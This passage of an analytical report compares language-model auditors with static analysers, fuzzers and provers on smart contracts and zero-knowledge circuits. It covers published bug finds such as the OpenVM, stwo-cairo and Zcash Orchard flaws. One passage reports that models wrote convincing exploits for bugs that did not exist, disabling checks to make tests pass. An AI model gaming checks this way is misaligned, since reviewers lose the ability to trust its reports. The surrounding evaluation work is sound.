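| Of these, wrong | 58 (23%) | 24 (9%) |
| Said the property fails | 235 | 232 |
| Of these, wrong | 56 (24%) | 18 (8%) |
| Gave no answer | 5 | 0 |

Certora was wrong in 23% of the cases where it reported a proof. It reasons about a simplified model of Solidity, which can differ from the real behaviour in unusual situations, and many of the test properties deliberately targeted those situations. The researchers also wrote the formal versions of the properties themselves, so any mistake in translation would be counted as the prover's error. The 23% therefore doesn't measure the error rate of a professional Certora audit, where specialists write the properties.

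Certora may report that a property fails because of a state that the contract can never reach. The researchers often had to add assumptions to exclude such states, or supply intermediate rules that the prover needed but couldn't derive. This work takes skill and probably makes up much of the cost of formal verification.

GPT-5 needed none of it and did equally well on the properties that Certora's language couldn't express. Relying on a model would have been a bad idea a year earlier, because GPT-4 got only 63% of all the tasks right, compared with GPT-5's 92%. But a model supports its "yes" with an argument in English that could contain a mistake, and it might give a different answer on the next run. The contracts were also tiny compared with those in real projects.

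The same researchers then gave GPT-5 about 70 properties from two real Certora audits, of the Safe wallet and the infiniFi protocol. Its disagreements with the prover were revealing:

- In 12 cases, the formal property didn't match the English description in the audit report. Some had extra assumptions and others had typing errors, such as "less than or equal" where the report said "less than".
- In six cases, Certora had checked an altered contract with one kind of call disabled. The report didn't mention this.
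- In four cases, GPT-5 made arithmetic mistakes with numbers in scientific notation.
- In three cases, GPT-5 missed a real violation.

The first two groups matter most to anyone relying on such a report, because every proof could be valid and the reader could still misunderstand what the auditors had proved. Using a model to compare each formal property with its description takes little compute, and a person needs only minutes to check the mismatches it reports.

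### Combining models with the older tools

Most current research combines these tools, and the results depend heavily on which one makes the final decision. The clearest test comes from Android drivers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tried to filter the false alarms out of 200 static analyser warnings, 40 of which were real bugs. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to drop, it discarded 11 to 18 of the real bugs, depending on the method. In the other design, GPT-5.5 only wrote a small program around the suspicious code to supply missing context, and a conventional analyser then decided which warnings to drop. This removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 real bugs.

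With 40 bugs, the Wilson interval for the share of bugs lost still extends to about 9%. Contracts may also be harder, because an analyser can only check for errors it has a definition for.

*Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* tested giving the model Slither's report along with the contract. The totals cover all 18 setups on the paper's pairs of buggy and sound contracts.

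| Instructions | Correct reports without Slither | With Slither | False reports without Slither | With Slither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 488 | 598 | 365 | 375 |
| Stricter | 359 | 465 | 261 | 227 |

The models seem to have got much of this apparent gain by copying Slither's findings. For one Qwen model, the number of reports that matched Slither's rose by 354%. The paper concludes that combining the two offers little over running them separately, which seems right, since a team would see those findings anyway in Slither's report. The copied findings were correct much more often than not. But Slither contributes almost nothing on real logic bugs, so the models would gain little by copying it there.

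The opposite arrangement uses an analyser to check the model's claims. *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* compares a model's findings with Slither's to catch invented bugs. This can work for reentrancy, but a filter that required Slither's agreement would have rejected almost every correct report in the LogicScan test. Agreement can also be weak evidence that a finding is correct. In *SmartEval* (2026), Slither reported the same category of bug as a model auditor 79% of the time, but it also reported an average of 6.4 issues per contract before the code was revised, so some matches would have happened by chance.

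*Neuroforger* (2026) describes a more reliable way to check whether a property holds. The model proposes a specific sequence of events that would break the property, and exact methods then certify or refute it. If they refute it, the model gets the reason and tries again. A certified counterexample is strong evidence of a bug, provided the property was specified correctly. The property may still be false if the model never finds a counterexample.

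Static analysis may be most useful for selecting the code that the model reads. LogicScan collects every function that the target calls and every function that changes the same variables. This cut the false-positive rate from 47% to 21% on the attacked contracts and from 53% to 38% on the contest projects. The analyser's lack of rules for business logic does no harm here because it isn't used to detect bugs. Heimdallr, the tool in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, similarly uses Slither to map which functions depend on each other before a model reads them in groups.

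LogicScan also tries to supply the missing statement of what a contract should do. It extracts rules from about 44,000 long-lived, heavily used contracts and asks a model whether the target omits a check that similar contracts make. This can find omissions like Euler's missing debt check. The method assumes that common practice is correct, but a new design may differ for good reason. Of its 75 false alarms on the two datasets of buggy contracts, 38 were harmless departures from the usual design. LogicScan also can't find bugs where tiny rounding errors add up over many transactions.

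A model can also write properties for a prover. PropertyGPT, an early example, generates them from the contract's code and from properties that experts wrote for other contracts, then passes them to a symbolic tool. Bartoletti and colleagues point out that PropertyGPT has the same limits as that tool, so it can't check whether users can always withdraw their money. Gao, Zhang and colleagues wanted to include PropertyGPT in their comparison but found no public version.

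A language model that derives properties from a contract's code can carry the code's bugs into the properties. If the code omits a debt check, the model may omit it from the property too, and the prover will then confirm that the buggy contract behaves as described. The properties should therefore come from the design documents or the developers, or at least somebody who knows the product should read them, since a page of properties is much quicker to read than the contract.

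### What a clean result is worth

It makes sense for most projects to run Slither on every change, because it takes seconds and catches some bugs that should never ship. The next step is to write down the rules that protect the contract's funds. A fuzzer, a prover and a model can all use these rules, so the work stays useful if the team changes tools. Proofs are best saved for the few properties whose failure would be ruinous.

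Model fees are usually small compared with the cost of checking the models' reports. LogicScan cost about $0.08 per 1,000 lines, not counting the cost of preparing its rules. A manual audit of the same amount of code costs around $2,500, according to the Heimdallr paper.

| Tool | What a clean result means | Typical errors | Cost | Same result each time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser (Slither) | No known pattern matched | Misses logic bugs and warns about safe code | Seconds of computing, plus time to sort the warnings | Yes, with the same version and settings |
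| Symbolic execution (Mythril) | No built-in rule failed on the paths it explored | Runs out of time and misses bugs it has rules for | Minutes per contract, often up to the time limit | Mostly, but slower computers may explore less |
| Fuzzer (ConFuzzius, Echidna) | No input it tried broke a rule | Never tries the right sequence, or lacks the right rule | Minutes or more of computing, plus time to write any rules | Only if the random choices are fixed |
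| Prover (Certora) | The written properties hold in the tool's model of the contract | Wrong or missing properties, simplified behaviour, impossible counterexamples | Mostly expert time | Usually, apart from timeouts |
| Language model alone | The model reported nothing, which guarantees nothing | Misses real bugs and reports false ones | Cents to tens of dollars per 1,000 lines, plus checking | No |
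| Model that writes properties for a prover | The properties that the model wrote hold in the prover's model | Properties that repeat the code's own mistakes | Model fees, plus an expert to read the properties | The proof usually, the choice of properties no |

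## Judging the published finds in proof circuits

EVMbench and Dedaub's test both count the contract bugs that an agent misses, but most of the evidence for proof circuits consists of posts about single finds, often by firms that sell the auditor they describe. Introducing a review of the Miden zkVM in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) writes that security firms, including his own, Trail of Bits, have published numerous posts about bugs their agents found. Such a post can show that a bug was real and that the tool found it at least once. To estimate recall or precision, a buyer would also need to know how many projects the firm scanned, how many bugs the tool missed in them and how many of its reports were wrong, but few posts give any of these numbers.

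Academic research doesn't yet show how reliably models find bugs in proof circuits. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (Xue, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write circuit code, which is a different skill. The only benchmark of models on known circuit bugs appears to be one from zkSecurity, the firm behind the CIRCL finds.

### A test on 70 known Circom bugs

zkSecurity maintains zkbugs, a public dataset of circuit vulnerabilities. By early 2025, zkSecurity had reproduced 22 of them and tried two conventional tools on those. The dataset now has 70 reproducible Circom bugs, and Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *Circom-Auditor*, used them to test a free "skill" for auditing circuits. With the skill, a coding agent divides the work among 17 subagents, which read the same code but look for different kinds of bugs. It then merges duplicates and checks whether a dishonest prover could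 really exploit what remains.

The researchers deleted each project's version history and switched off web access so that the models couldn't look up the fix. A documented bug counted as found only if the final report described it. In one mode, the agent received only the faulty circuit and the circuits it depends on. In the other, which covers 56 bugs, it received the whole codebase.

| Auditor | Isolated circuits, of 70 | Whole codebases, of 56 |
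|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the skill | 66 (94%) | 40 (71%) |
| GPT-5.5 with the skill | 64 (91%) | 14 (25%) |
| Ecne | 30 (43%) | 8 (14%) |
| Circomspect | 30 or fewer | 13 (23%) |
| Picus, open-source version | 30 or fewer | 0 |

(Circomspect is a static analyser for Circom. Ecne and Picus try to prove that a circuit's equations leave the prover no choice of values. All of the older tools failed on part of the benchmark because of compilation errors and timeouts.)

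On isolated circuits, the two models differ by two bugs, which is noise. The whole codebases are closer to a real audit, where nobody knows in advance which circuit has the bug. If the 56 bugs in the whole-codebase test are a subset of the 70 tested in isolation, Claude Opus 4.8 found at least 52 of them in isolation. It therefore missed at least 12 bugs in the full codebase that it found when given only the right circuit. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 missed at least 36. Its whole-codebase total was about the same as that of Circomspect, whose 13 hits came from generic warnings.

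Chaliasos and Pham suspect that GPT-5.5 did badly because its scaffold, Codex, has a smaller context window, so the model can take in less text at once. With whole codebases, the median Claude run grew from 14 minutes to 19, while the median Codex run shrank from 9 minutes to 8. These times are consistent with their explanation, but also with runs that simply ended too early. GPT-5.5 had been well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on EVMbench, which tests smart contracts, so a team choosing a model for circuits shouldn't rely on rankings from contracts.

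Because zkbugs is public, Chaliasos and Pham treat the absolute numbers as an upper bound. The firm that maintains the dataset also wrote the skill, partly from mistakes it keeps finding in its audits, so the checklists may suit these 70 bugs better than new ones. The test had no run without the skill, so it is unclear how much of the 94% the models could have achieved alone. Each model had one attempt per bug.

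The results also don't measure false alarms. Every test case had a bug, and the scoring, like EVMbench's, didn't count anything else the agent reported. For a whole codebase, the best available recall figure is 71%, with a Wilson interval from about 59% to 82%, and precision is unknown.

### Earlier experiments on freshly audited circuits

An older set of experiments had less trouble with contamination but produced no counts. zkSecurity's *Bug Hunt* describes SnarkSentinel, an experimental tool that the firm later developed into its commercial auditor, zkao. In 2025, zkSecurity ran SnarkSentinel on open-source projects and on circuits that its own auditors had finished reviewing the same week. The model is unlikely to have seen the findings from those recent audits.

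The tool was good at finding minor, well-known bugs and at comparing a specification with its implementation. It did much worse on the critical bugs that the auditors had found. It often flagged the right part of the code but reported an unrelated problem. It described one critical bug as minor, and it dismissed another by quoting the project's documentation, which wrongly assumed that 2,048-bit numbers are always too hard to factor. The newer skill encourages developers to give the agent protocol notes explaining what the code should do. This is sensible advice, but an agent can evidently adopt mistakes from the notes.

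Some of the trouble came from the Circom language. An assert statement, for example, doesn't add an equation to the circuit, so a dishonest prover can ignore it. Even the best models of the time sometimes got questions like this wrong until the researchers gave them most of Circom's documentation.

Adding more of the project's code was less useful. The results were poor when the researchers pasted in everything that mattered, but the model sometimes found a known bug when they selected only the code relevant to it. The August 2026 benchmark shows the same pattern with much better results, which suggests that models still find it harder to locate a circuit bug than to recognise one.

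False alarms were SnarkSentinel's biggest problem, and sorting through them took more time than any other part of the research. The tool did find one critical bug in public code, in a library from PSE, an Ethereum research group. The library lets a prover show that an item belongs to a long list. Some of its inputs should have been 0 or 1, but no equation forced them to be, so a dishonest prover could pass off any item as being on the list. SnarkSentinel didn't identify the bug as critical, and PSE already knew about it and had fixed it in a newer version.

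### A missing check in OpenVM

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes scans of OpenVM, a zkVM that the company Axiom helps develop. The scans began around March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, using a simple prompt first and then expert-written skills. Chaliasos and Pham repeated them when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out. The models rated several findings Critical or High. These findings described the code accurately, but none was exploitable, and the reviewers downgraded them all to "Informative".

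The researchers then ran zkao on the same code for more than nine and a half hours. It returned many findings, more than they had time to examine in depth. On a quick pass, one stood out as a critical soundness bug, now listed as CVE-2026-46669. OpenVM's maintainers agreed that it was critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0.

The bug was in a guest library, which is code that developers call from the programs they run on the zkVM. This library checks pairings, an operation on elliptic curves. Many proof systems and signature schemes accept a proof or signature only if a particular product of pairings equals one. Calculating this product in full is slow, so the library lets the prover supply helper values and checks a simpler equation instead. This shortcut is safe only if one of the helper values belongs to a restricted set, but the library didn't check this. A dishonest prover could therefore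 get any false pairing equation accepted. The fix for the library consists of three comparisons. The is-zero circuit without its second equation has a similar weakness.

The bug was in this library, not in OpenVM's proving system. The system would have correctly proved that a program ran as written, but the program itself would have accepted a false claim. Only applications that check pairings through the library were exposed. These could include bridges between blockchains and systems that process Ethereum transactions in bulk, so the damage might still have been large.

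Chaliasos and Pham attribute the failure of the plain scans to the structure of a zkVM. In an ordinary cryptography library, an agent can give each subagent one folder and collect the bugs. In a zkVM, two modules can each be secure and still be insecure together, so a subagent has to report what its module assumes about the others. A report that is too short omits the detail that the bug depends on, and one that is too long overflows the main agent's context. Chaliasos and Pham designed zkao with this problem in mind, and they write that the find confirmed their hypothesis.

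The hypothesis is plausible, but this find hardly tests it. The zkao run differed from the plain scans in several ways, including the firm's own audit procedures, how agents passed information to each other and probably the running time. The procedure that found the bug also compared the code with academic literature, and the paper that introduced the pairing shortcut states the restriction that the library failed to enforce. The missing check belonged in a single routine, so someone with the paper open could have noticed the omission without understanding how the rest of the zkVM fits together. Reading the right paper may have mattered more than tracking dependencies.

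A better test would give a plain model only the pairing library and the paper. If the model found the bug, piecemeal review would have been enough in this case. The plain scans also used models that are now several generations old, and nobody has reported how newer models do on the same version of OpenVM.

### A forged proof in Starknet's proof system

Ten days after that post, Axiom published its own find. Yi Sun (2026), in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, describes a soundness bug in stwo-cairo, the software that the company StarkWare uses to make and check proofs for Starknet. Starknet runs transactions on its own blockchain and uses these proofs to settle them on Ethereum. It held about $400 million in user assets in early July 2026.

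Axiom's auditor is a group of agents that proposes possible bugs, discards those it judges false and tries to demonstrate the rest. According to Sun, it ran autonomously from a general prompt to investigate stwo-cairo, and nobody directed it to a particular component. Unlike an off-the-shelf model, the agents had Axiom's private database of security issues from its reviews of OpenVM, paired with false positives that the auditor had raised in the past. Sun considers this database critical for avoiding many wrong reports.

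A stwo-cairo proof contains sums that should add up to zero when the statement is true. The verifier took one of them from the prover without binding the prover to a particular value, so a dishonest prover could adjust it until the total was zero. The security firm OtterSec (2026) had described prover-supplied values of this sort as "the usual suspects" in a March post about zkVM bugs. The find is therefore good evidence that an agent can locate a known type of weakness in a large production system, but not that it can discover a new type.

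The confirmation is unusually strong. Axiom's auditor modified the prover to produce a proof of a multiplication with the wrong answer, and both of StarkWare's unmodified verifiers accepted it. The demonstration would be worthless with a modified verifier, but changing the prover is fair because an attacker would control it.

That distinction matters because the demonstrations models produce are often invalid. Chaliasos and Pham tried to automate their checking by asking a model to turn its report into a working exploit, reasoning that if the exploit ran, the bug must be real. But the models were very good at writing convincing exploits for bugs that didn't exist, using tricks that can also make a contract test pass, such as disabling checks. Reviewing these exploits took longer than reviewing the original reports would have. For a claimed soundness bug, a reviewer can avoid much of this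 work by running the forged proof against a fresh copy of the official verifier and confirming that the statement is false.

Axiom reported the bug to StarkWare on 5 June with a suggested patch. Sun writes that StarkWare deployed a fix soon afterwards and paid a "generous" bounty, but doesn't give the amount. Only an authorised prover can submit proofs on Starknet, so an outsider would have had to take over that prover before using the bug to steal the $400 million the system held.

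The first version of Sun's post claimed that the bug had been in stwo-cairo since StarkWare published the code, and that an audit by zkSecurity had missed it. After zkSecurity objected, Axiom checked the version that zkSecurity had audited in July 2025 and found that it handled the value correctly. StarkWare had introduced the bug while reorganising the code in June 2026, at most a few days before Axiom reported it on 5 June.

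The original post said that a machine had found a mistake that specialist auditors overlooked. Axiom corrected the post in August to say that no auditor had been asked to review the code containing the mistake. The find is therefore a good argument for scanning code again whenever it changes, but it doesn't help compare the machine with the auditors.

Axiom built its auditor to search OpenVM continuously, but zkSecurity's tool found the pairing bug there. Neither firm has said whether Axiom's auditor examined the library and missed the bug or never examined it.

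### Flaws in written proofs

Every proof circuit is based on a protocol, and cryptographers usually support the protocol's security with a written proof. The proof typically argues that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. An error in this argument can be as damaging as a missing equation in the circuit, and it is much harder to confirm.

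Practical attacks on cryptographic schemes are as easy to check as forged proofs. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) has 191 tasks in which a model must attack a real scheme, and a program checks each attack by running it on a fresh instance. No comparable test exists for a proof written in prose, because the argument may have a gap even when the scheme is secure and there is no attack to find. Other errors may be easy to repair. An expert has to judge whether the assumptions, the definition of a successful attack and the probability bounds support the conclusion.

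*Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (late November 2026) describes a system called A0 that tries to make this judgement explicit. It relies on three documents, which the researchers call "books". One guides the search for flaws, another lists the reference flaws in each test case, and the third sets out how to award credit. Experts decide cases the books don't cover and revise the books accordingly. The abstract presents the scoring method as the main contribution and gives no detection rates.

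Unlike EVMbench and Nethermind's scorer, this design lets experts examine a finding that isn't in the answer key and add it if it is right. This should make the key more accurate over time, but it takes a lot of expert work, and scores from before and after a revision aren't directly comparable. If the experts mostly add flaws that A0 reported, the key could gradually favour A0 over other systems.

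The other evidence on written proofs also consists of single successes. In February 2026, zkSecurity summarised how Google Research used Gemini to find a bug in a cryptography paper on a type of short proof. Errors in papers matter for circuits too. The OpenVM bug arose because the code omitted a condition stated in a paper, and if the paper had also omitted it, an agent that compared the two would have found nothing wrong.

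### The scans nobody publishes

The success rate behind a published find could be almost anything. Suppose a tool has only a 2% chance of finding a serious bug in any given project. If a firm scans n projects, its chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If a tool finds a bug in 2% of projects, a firm that runs it on 200 projects has about a 98% chance of at least one find and can expect around four. The firm could then publish four impressive and truthful posts about a tool that found nothing in the other 196 projects.

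zkSecurity has disclosed more about its scans than most. In their post on CIRCL, Chaliasos and Pham write that they scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and ended up with over a thousand candidate findings. Their experts check every bug before reporting it, and this checking has become the bottleneck, so they gave priority to popular and well-maintained projects. The series *AI meets Cryptography* has so far covered 12 confirmed bugs. Seven were in CIRCL, one was in OpenVM and four were in a library from Bron Labs for computing jointly on secret data. None of the 12 was in a hand-written circuit.

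Only twelve of a thousand candidates were confirmed as bugs, but the tools may have been right more than 1% of the time, because many candidates may not have had a proper review and others may be real bugs that the maintainers haven't fixed yet. The published numbers are consistent with a true precision of a few percent or well over half. The firm promises on its sales page for zkao, *AI Bug Detection for Cryptography Code*, that "every finding is worth your time", but its own researchers didn't have time to go through all the findings on OpenVM.

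The choice of targets also affects how well zkao compares with plain models. zkSecurity's original rule was to run zkao only on projects where plain models had already found a real bug. Chaliasos and Pham report that in most of these cases zkao found all the same bugs, plus more severe ones. But these projects were already known to contain bugs that a language model can find. OpenVM was an exception to the rule, but it is a single case.

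| | OpenVM | stwo-cairo |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the find | zkSecurity, which sells the auditor | Axiom, which built the auditor for its own code |
| Failed attempts on the same code | Plain scans with two generations of models | None mentioned |
| Running time | More than 9.5 hours | Not stated |
| Model behind the successful run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Other findings from that run | "Many", not all of them reviewed | Not stated |
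| Confirmation | Brief review by zkSecurity, then the maintainers | Forged proof, then a fix by StarkWare |

Few people write a post about finding nothing, so failed scans are missing from the record, which makes the tools look better than they are. Other gaps make them look worse. Firms normally wait until developers have fixed a bug before publishing it, so some bugs that agents have found must still be secret. Blockhead's *Claude AI Finds Critical Vulnerability in Zcash* (2026), for example, reported the Orchard flaw only after an emergency upgrade. Some developers may also fix a bug quietly, and an attacker who finds one has good reason not to disclose it. These gaps don't offset each other predictably, so a success rate can't be calculated from the number of published finds.

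Researchers can avoid part of the problem by reporting their failures. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used agents to look for weaknesses in published cryptographic schemes. Eight of the schemes did not meet their stated parameters or claims, and the paper also describes three targets that yielded no attack. For circuits, an audit firm could repeat zkSecurity's 2025 experiment with current models, running them on every circuit it finishes auditing, before the audit report comes out. It would then need to publish how many of the auditors' bugs the models found and how many of the models' other reports were wrong, including for audits where the models found nothing.

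## A worked case: the Zcash Orchard flaw

The flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool is better documented publicly than most flaws found in proof circuits. The organisation that hired the researcher explained its decision, the developers published a timeline of the repair, and an audit firm had just finished searching the same code with slightly older models.

### Four years in use, then one day

In May 2022, Zcash activated Orchard, the newest of its pools for holding and sending its coins (ZEC) without revealing amounts or addresses. According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), multiple audits missed the flaw.

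In April 2026, Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby part-time for three months, explaining that bug reports were arriving faster than before. In March, an outside researcher had used AI to find a critical bug that had been in Zcash's node software for nearly six years. Hornby had worked on Zcash since before its launch, including as a security engineer at the Electric Coin Company, one of Zcash's main developers.

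Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby used it to find the flaw the next day. The table follows the developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, with a few details from other reports. ZODL is the Zcash Open Development Lab, whose engineers wrote the fix. Times from 1 June are US Eastern.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 May, about 6 p.m. | One of Hornby's agents flagged the flaw |
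| 29 May, 11:53 p.m. | Hornby reported it to ZODL |
| 30 May | ZODL's engineers confirmed it within hours and chose a way to repair it |
| 31 May, evening | Private talks with miners and exchanges began |
| 1 June, 10 p.m. | The first attempt to suspend Orchard failed |
| 2 June, about midnight | A second attempt succeeded |
| 3 June, 12:05 a.m. | An upgrade with a corrected circuit reopened Orchard |
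| 4 June | Shielded Labs published its disclosure |

Shielded Labs dates the completed repair to 2 June. The difference may just be due to time zones, since 12:05 a.m. Eastern is still the previous evening farther west.

To spend a coin in Orchard, a user proves that they own it and publishes a marker, which the network uses to reject a second spend of the same coin. The proof includes a multiplication on an elliptic curve. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the circuit was under-constrained, so a dishonest prover could use false inputs in this multiplication and still produce a proof that the network accepted as valid. The prover could then spend one coin repeatedly under different markers, in effect counterfeiting money. As with the is-zero circuit, normal use never exposed the missing constraint.

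ZODL repaired the flaw in two steps because anyone who compared the old and new code could have worked out the flaw from a direct fix. The first step switched Orchard off, and it stayed off for about 24 hours. Miners and exchanges had to install each change themselves. After the second step, some forum users complained that their wallets or the sites that display transactions were still following the old version of the chain.

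### What the model did and what the expert did

Hornby had built a set of auditing agents specifically for Zcash. Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026) reports that he ran them at maximum effort on halo2, the proof software behind Orchard, including the Orchard circuit. He told them to look for failures of soundness and zero knowledge.

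One agent flagged the missing constraint and suggested that it could allow double-spending. Claude then helped Hornby write a working exploit, first for a similar circuit and then for the real one. This took about six hours and, according to Hornby, only a few hints. He ran the exploit on a private test network with the same validation rules as the real network, until his test wallet held more than 10 million ZEC, nearly half of the 21 million that can ever exist.

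The model therefore found the flaw, identified its possible consequences and did much of the work of demonstrating it. Hornby chose the target and the kind of bug to look for, built the tools and checked the result. It is harder to say which of these contributions was decisive.

Expertise alone had not been enough. Hornby had spent years on Zcash's security, and so had other specialists, while the flaw sat in the code. (That doesn't mean each of them had studied this particular multiplication.)

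An AI-assisted audit with older models had apparently not found the flaw either. Least Authority's *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a seven-week project that ended on 29 May, the day Hornby found the flaw.

| | Least Authority's audit | Hornby's review |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Code | Five repositories, including Orchard and halo2 | halo2 and the Orchard circuit |
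| Looking for | Many kinds of security bug, with particular attention to soundness | Failures of soundness and zero knowledge |
| Time spent searching | Two to three weeks | About a day with the new model |
| Result | 47 confirmed issues, six of them rated High | The Orchard flaw |

Least Authority confirmed 13 issues in Orchard and halo2, one of them rated High. It doesn't say whether the Orchard flaw was among them, but it very probably wasn't. The developers credit Hornby alone with the discovery, and Least Authority notes that it didn't get to try Opus 4.8. BlockSec also writes that earlier audits of the circuit with older models missed the bug.

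The timing suggests that the new model made the difference, but Hornby's review also had a narrower scope and used different tools. The narrower scope can't be the whole explanation, because Least Authority also narrowed its search in later rounds by giving the agents specific attack scenarios and selected parts of the code. It may still have mattered that Hornby chose the right target.

QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) gives the only direct figure on how much the choice of target mattered. It reports that Opus 4.8 found the bug when someone pointed it at the multiplication code, but missed it "three out of four times" in broader runs. QuillAudits, which sells audits, gives no source for this. If the figure is right, the choice of target mattered a great deal even with Opus 4.8. That would fit zkSecurity's test on known Circom bugs, where the same model did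 better on isolated circuits than on whole codebases.

BlockSec concludes that neither the expert nor the model was sufficient alone, and that experts working interactively with AI are the most effective combination. Its evidence doesn't fully support this. The earlier failures with AI involved older models, and Least Authority's auditors had guided the search and checked the findings, so that audit also combined experts with AI. If QuillAudits' figure is right, Opus 4.8 could sometimes have found the flaw without a Zcash specialist, or at least without anyone telling it which part of the circuit to read.

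A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could run Hornby's agents on the old circuit with Opus 4.7, and run Opus 4.8 on it with a plain prompt, repeating each test many times. Both models came out before the disclosure, so their training data can't have included it. Later models may have been trained on it, so they are unsuitable for this test.

### Whether someone used the flaw first

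Orchard's privacy also hides any past counterfeiting. A forged spend would have left a valid proof and a fresh marker on the blockchain, just like an honest one. Wilcox and colleagues therefore say that cryptography alone can't settle whether anyone exploited the flaw before the repair.

The developers' post sounds more reassuring, stating that the total supply of ZEC "remains safe" and that nobody has detected unauthorised coins. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply* reports a similar view from the Zcash Foundation. These statements are compatible with Shielded Labs' warning, because Zcash's "turnstile" stops more value from leaving a pool than has entered it. Forged coins could never push the total above 21 million, but an attacker could withdraw them in place of honest users' coins. BlockSec points out that an attacker who withdrew small amounts might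 go unnoticed until honest users tried to withdraw more than the pool had left.

Shielded Labs still thinks it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before it was repaired. It argues that few attackers could have found a flaw that some of the world's best cryptographers had missed for years. It also says that it hired Hornby, whom it considers one of the most skilled people in the field, specifically to find such flaws before attackers did, and that the quick repair left attackers little time to exploit this one after he found it.

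The argument from years of scrutiny is the only one that covers most of the four years, and it is weaker than it seems. Suppose 30 experts had looked closely at the circuit and none had found the flaw. At the 95% confidence level, each could still have had up to about a 10% chance of finding it. If five equally skilled attackers had also looked, the chance that at least one found it could be as high as 40%. The real numbers are unknown, and the chance may well be far lower. But attackers, unlike honest experts, don't report what they find, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacker found the flaw than that no expert did.

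Hiring Hornby and repairing the flaw quickly mainly reduced the risk from attackers with the newest models. Shielded Labs says he used tools "available only to white-hat security researchers", people who look for bugs in order to fix them. This claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's release of Opus 4.8 the day before, unless he had special access. If attackers could use the same model, Hornby was at most a few days ahead of them.

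Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, objects that no one can know whether the flaw was used to steal money, and sees this fragility as a basic problem with blockchains. A commenter replied that a planned upgrade would let anyone check. Shielded Labs has proposed a new pool and a count of all coins moved into it from Orchard. On the Zcash forum, another commenter worried that an attacker could move forged coins across before honest users moved theirs. A shortfall would then reveal the counterfeiting, but honest users who moved late might bear the loss.

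Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, called the disclosure the "cleanest counterpoint" yet to the view that AI favours attackers, which Manuel Aráoz had defended a week earlier. The disclosure is a good example of a defender using AI to find a serious bug, but it has a weakness as a counterexample because nobody can rule out that an attacker found the bug first.

### The fall in price

ZEC's price fell after the repair, when the public learned what the flaw could have done. By the evening of Thursday 4 June, it was down 31% in 24 hours to $409.64, which implies a price of about $594 a day earlier. Unchained reports that most of the fall came in the five hours after Shielded Labs' disclosure. Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026) put the fall at more than 40% on 5 June.

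The price then partly recovered. The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* linked the rebound to news of a post published on a Sunday, apparently 7 June. A 42% rise after a 40% fall would still leave the price about 15% below where it started. On 10 June, Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News reported a larger fall of roughly 60%, or more than $4 billion in market value, but didn't say which dates it was comparing.

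The corrected circuit had been running for more than a day when the disclosure came out, so an unpatched flaw can't explain the fall. Doubt about the existing coins probably explains some of it. The investor Arthur Hayes announced that he had sold all his ZEC, because a private currency "demands perfection" and he could no longer be sure of the supply. But Mert Mumtaz, who runs the blockchain company Helius, thought the search and quick repair should raise confidence in Zcash. Some holders may also have sold because they expected AI to find more bugs, a worry that came up on the Zcash forum.

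### What a clean review adds

Shielded Labs had begun another round of research with Hornby and Anthropic by the time it published the disclosure. A later review with one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models reportedly found no further serious bugs. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to find such a bug if one existed.

Suppose a team thinks there is a probability q that a serious bug remains, and the review has a chance r of finding it. After a clean review, the probability is

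q(1 − r)/(1 − qr)

If the team starts at 30%, the result is as follows.

| Chance that the review finds the bug | Probability that a bug remains |
|---|---|
| 25% (Opus 4.8 in broad runs, according to QuillAudits) | 24% |
| 71% (Opus 4.8 on known Circom bugs in whole codebases) | 11% |
| 95% (an assumed value) | 2% |

A Mythos model is probably better at this than Opus 4.8, but zkSecurity's benchmark didn't include one, so it is hard to know which row to use. Any bug still in Orchard has survived years of expert review, Least Authority's audit and Hornby's search, so it is likely to be harder to find than the average benchmark bug. That makes the true r lower than a benchmark score suggests.

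Four independent runs, each with a 25% chance of finding a bug, would find it 68% of the time, and four clean results would cut the chance that the code has a bug from 30% to about 12%. But runs of the same model on the same code tend to miss the same bugs, so repeating the review helps less than this, and the remaining chance would be higher than 12%.

When Shielded Labs hired Hornby, it hoped that the teams searching Zcash would all eventually stop finding anything. It thought this would give confidence that an attacker with off-the-shelf AI tools wouldn't find anything either. That is a sensible target, but the confidence lasts only until better tools come out. On 28 May, fixing everything Least Authority had confirmed in Orchard and halo2 would still have left the counterfeiting flaw in place.

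A clean result also applies only to the code examined. In *Zcash Orchard*, a later audit, zkSecurity excluded the parts of the halo2 software that Orchard doesn't use, at the client's request, but warned that some of them have known soundness bugs. Another project that uses halo2 could be exposed to those bugs even if Orchard's circuit had none. Shielded Labs has started a project to prove the Orchard circuit correct, which would give a different kind of assurance from another search for bugs.

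### What one success says about reliability

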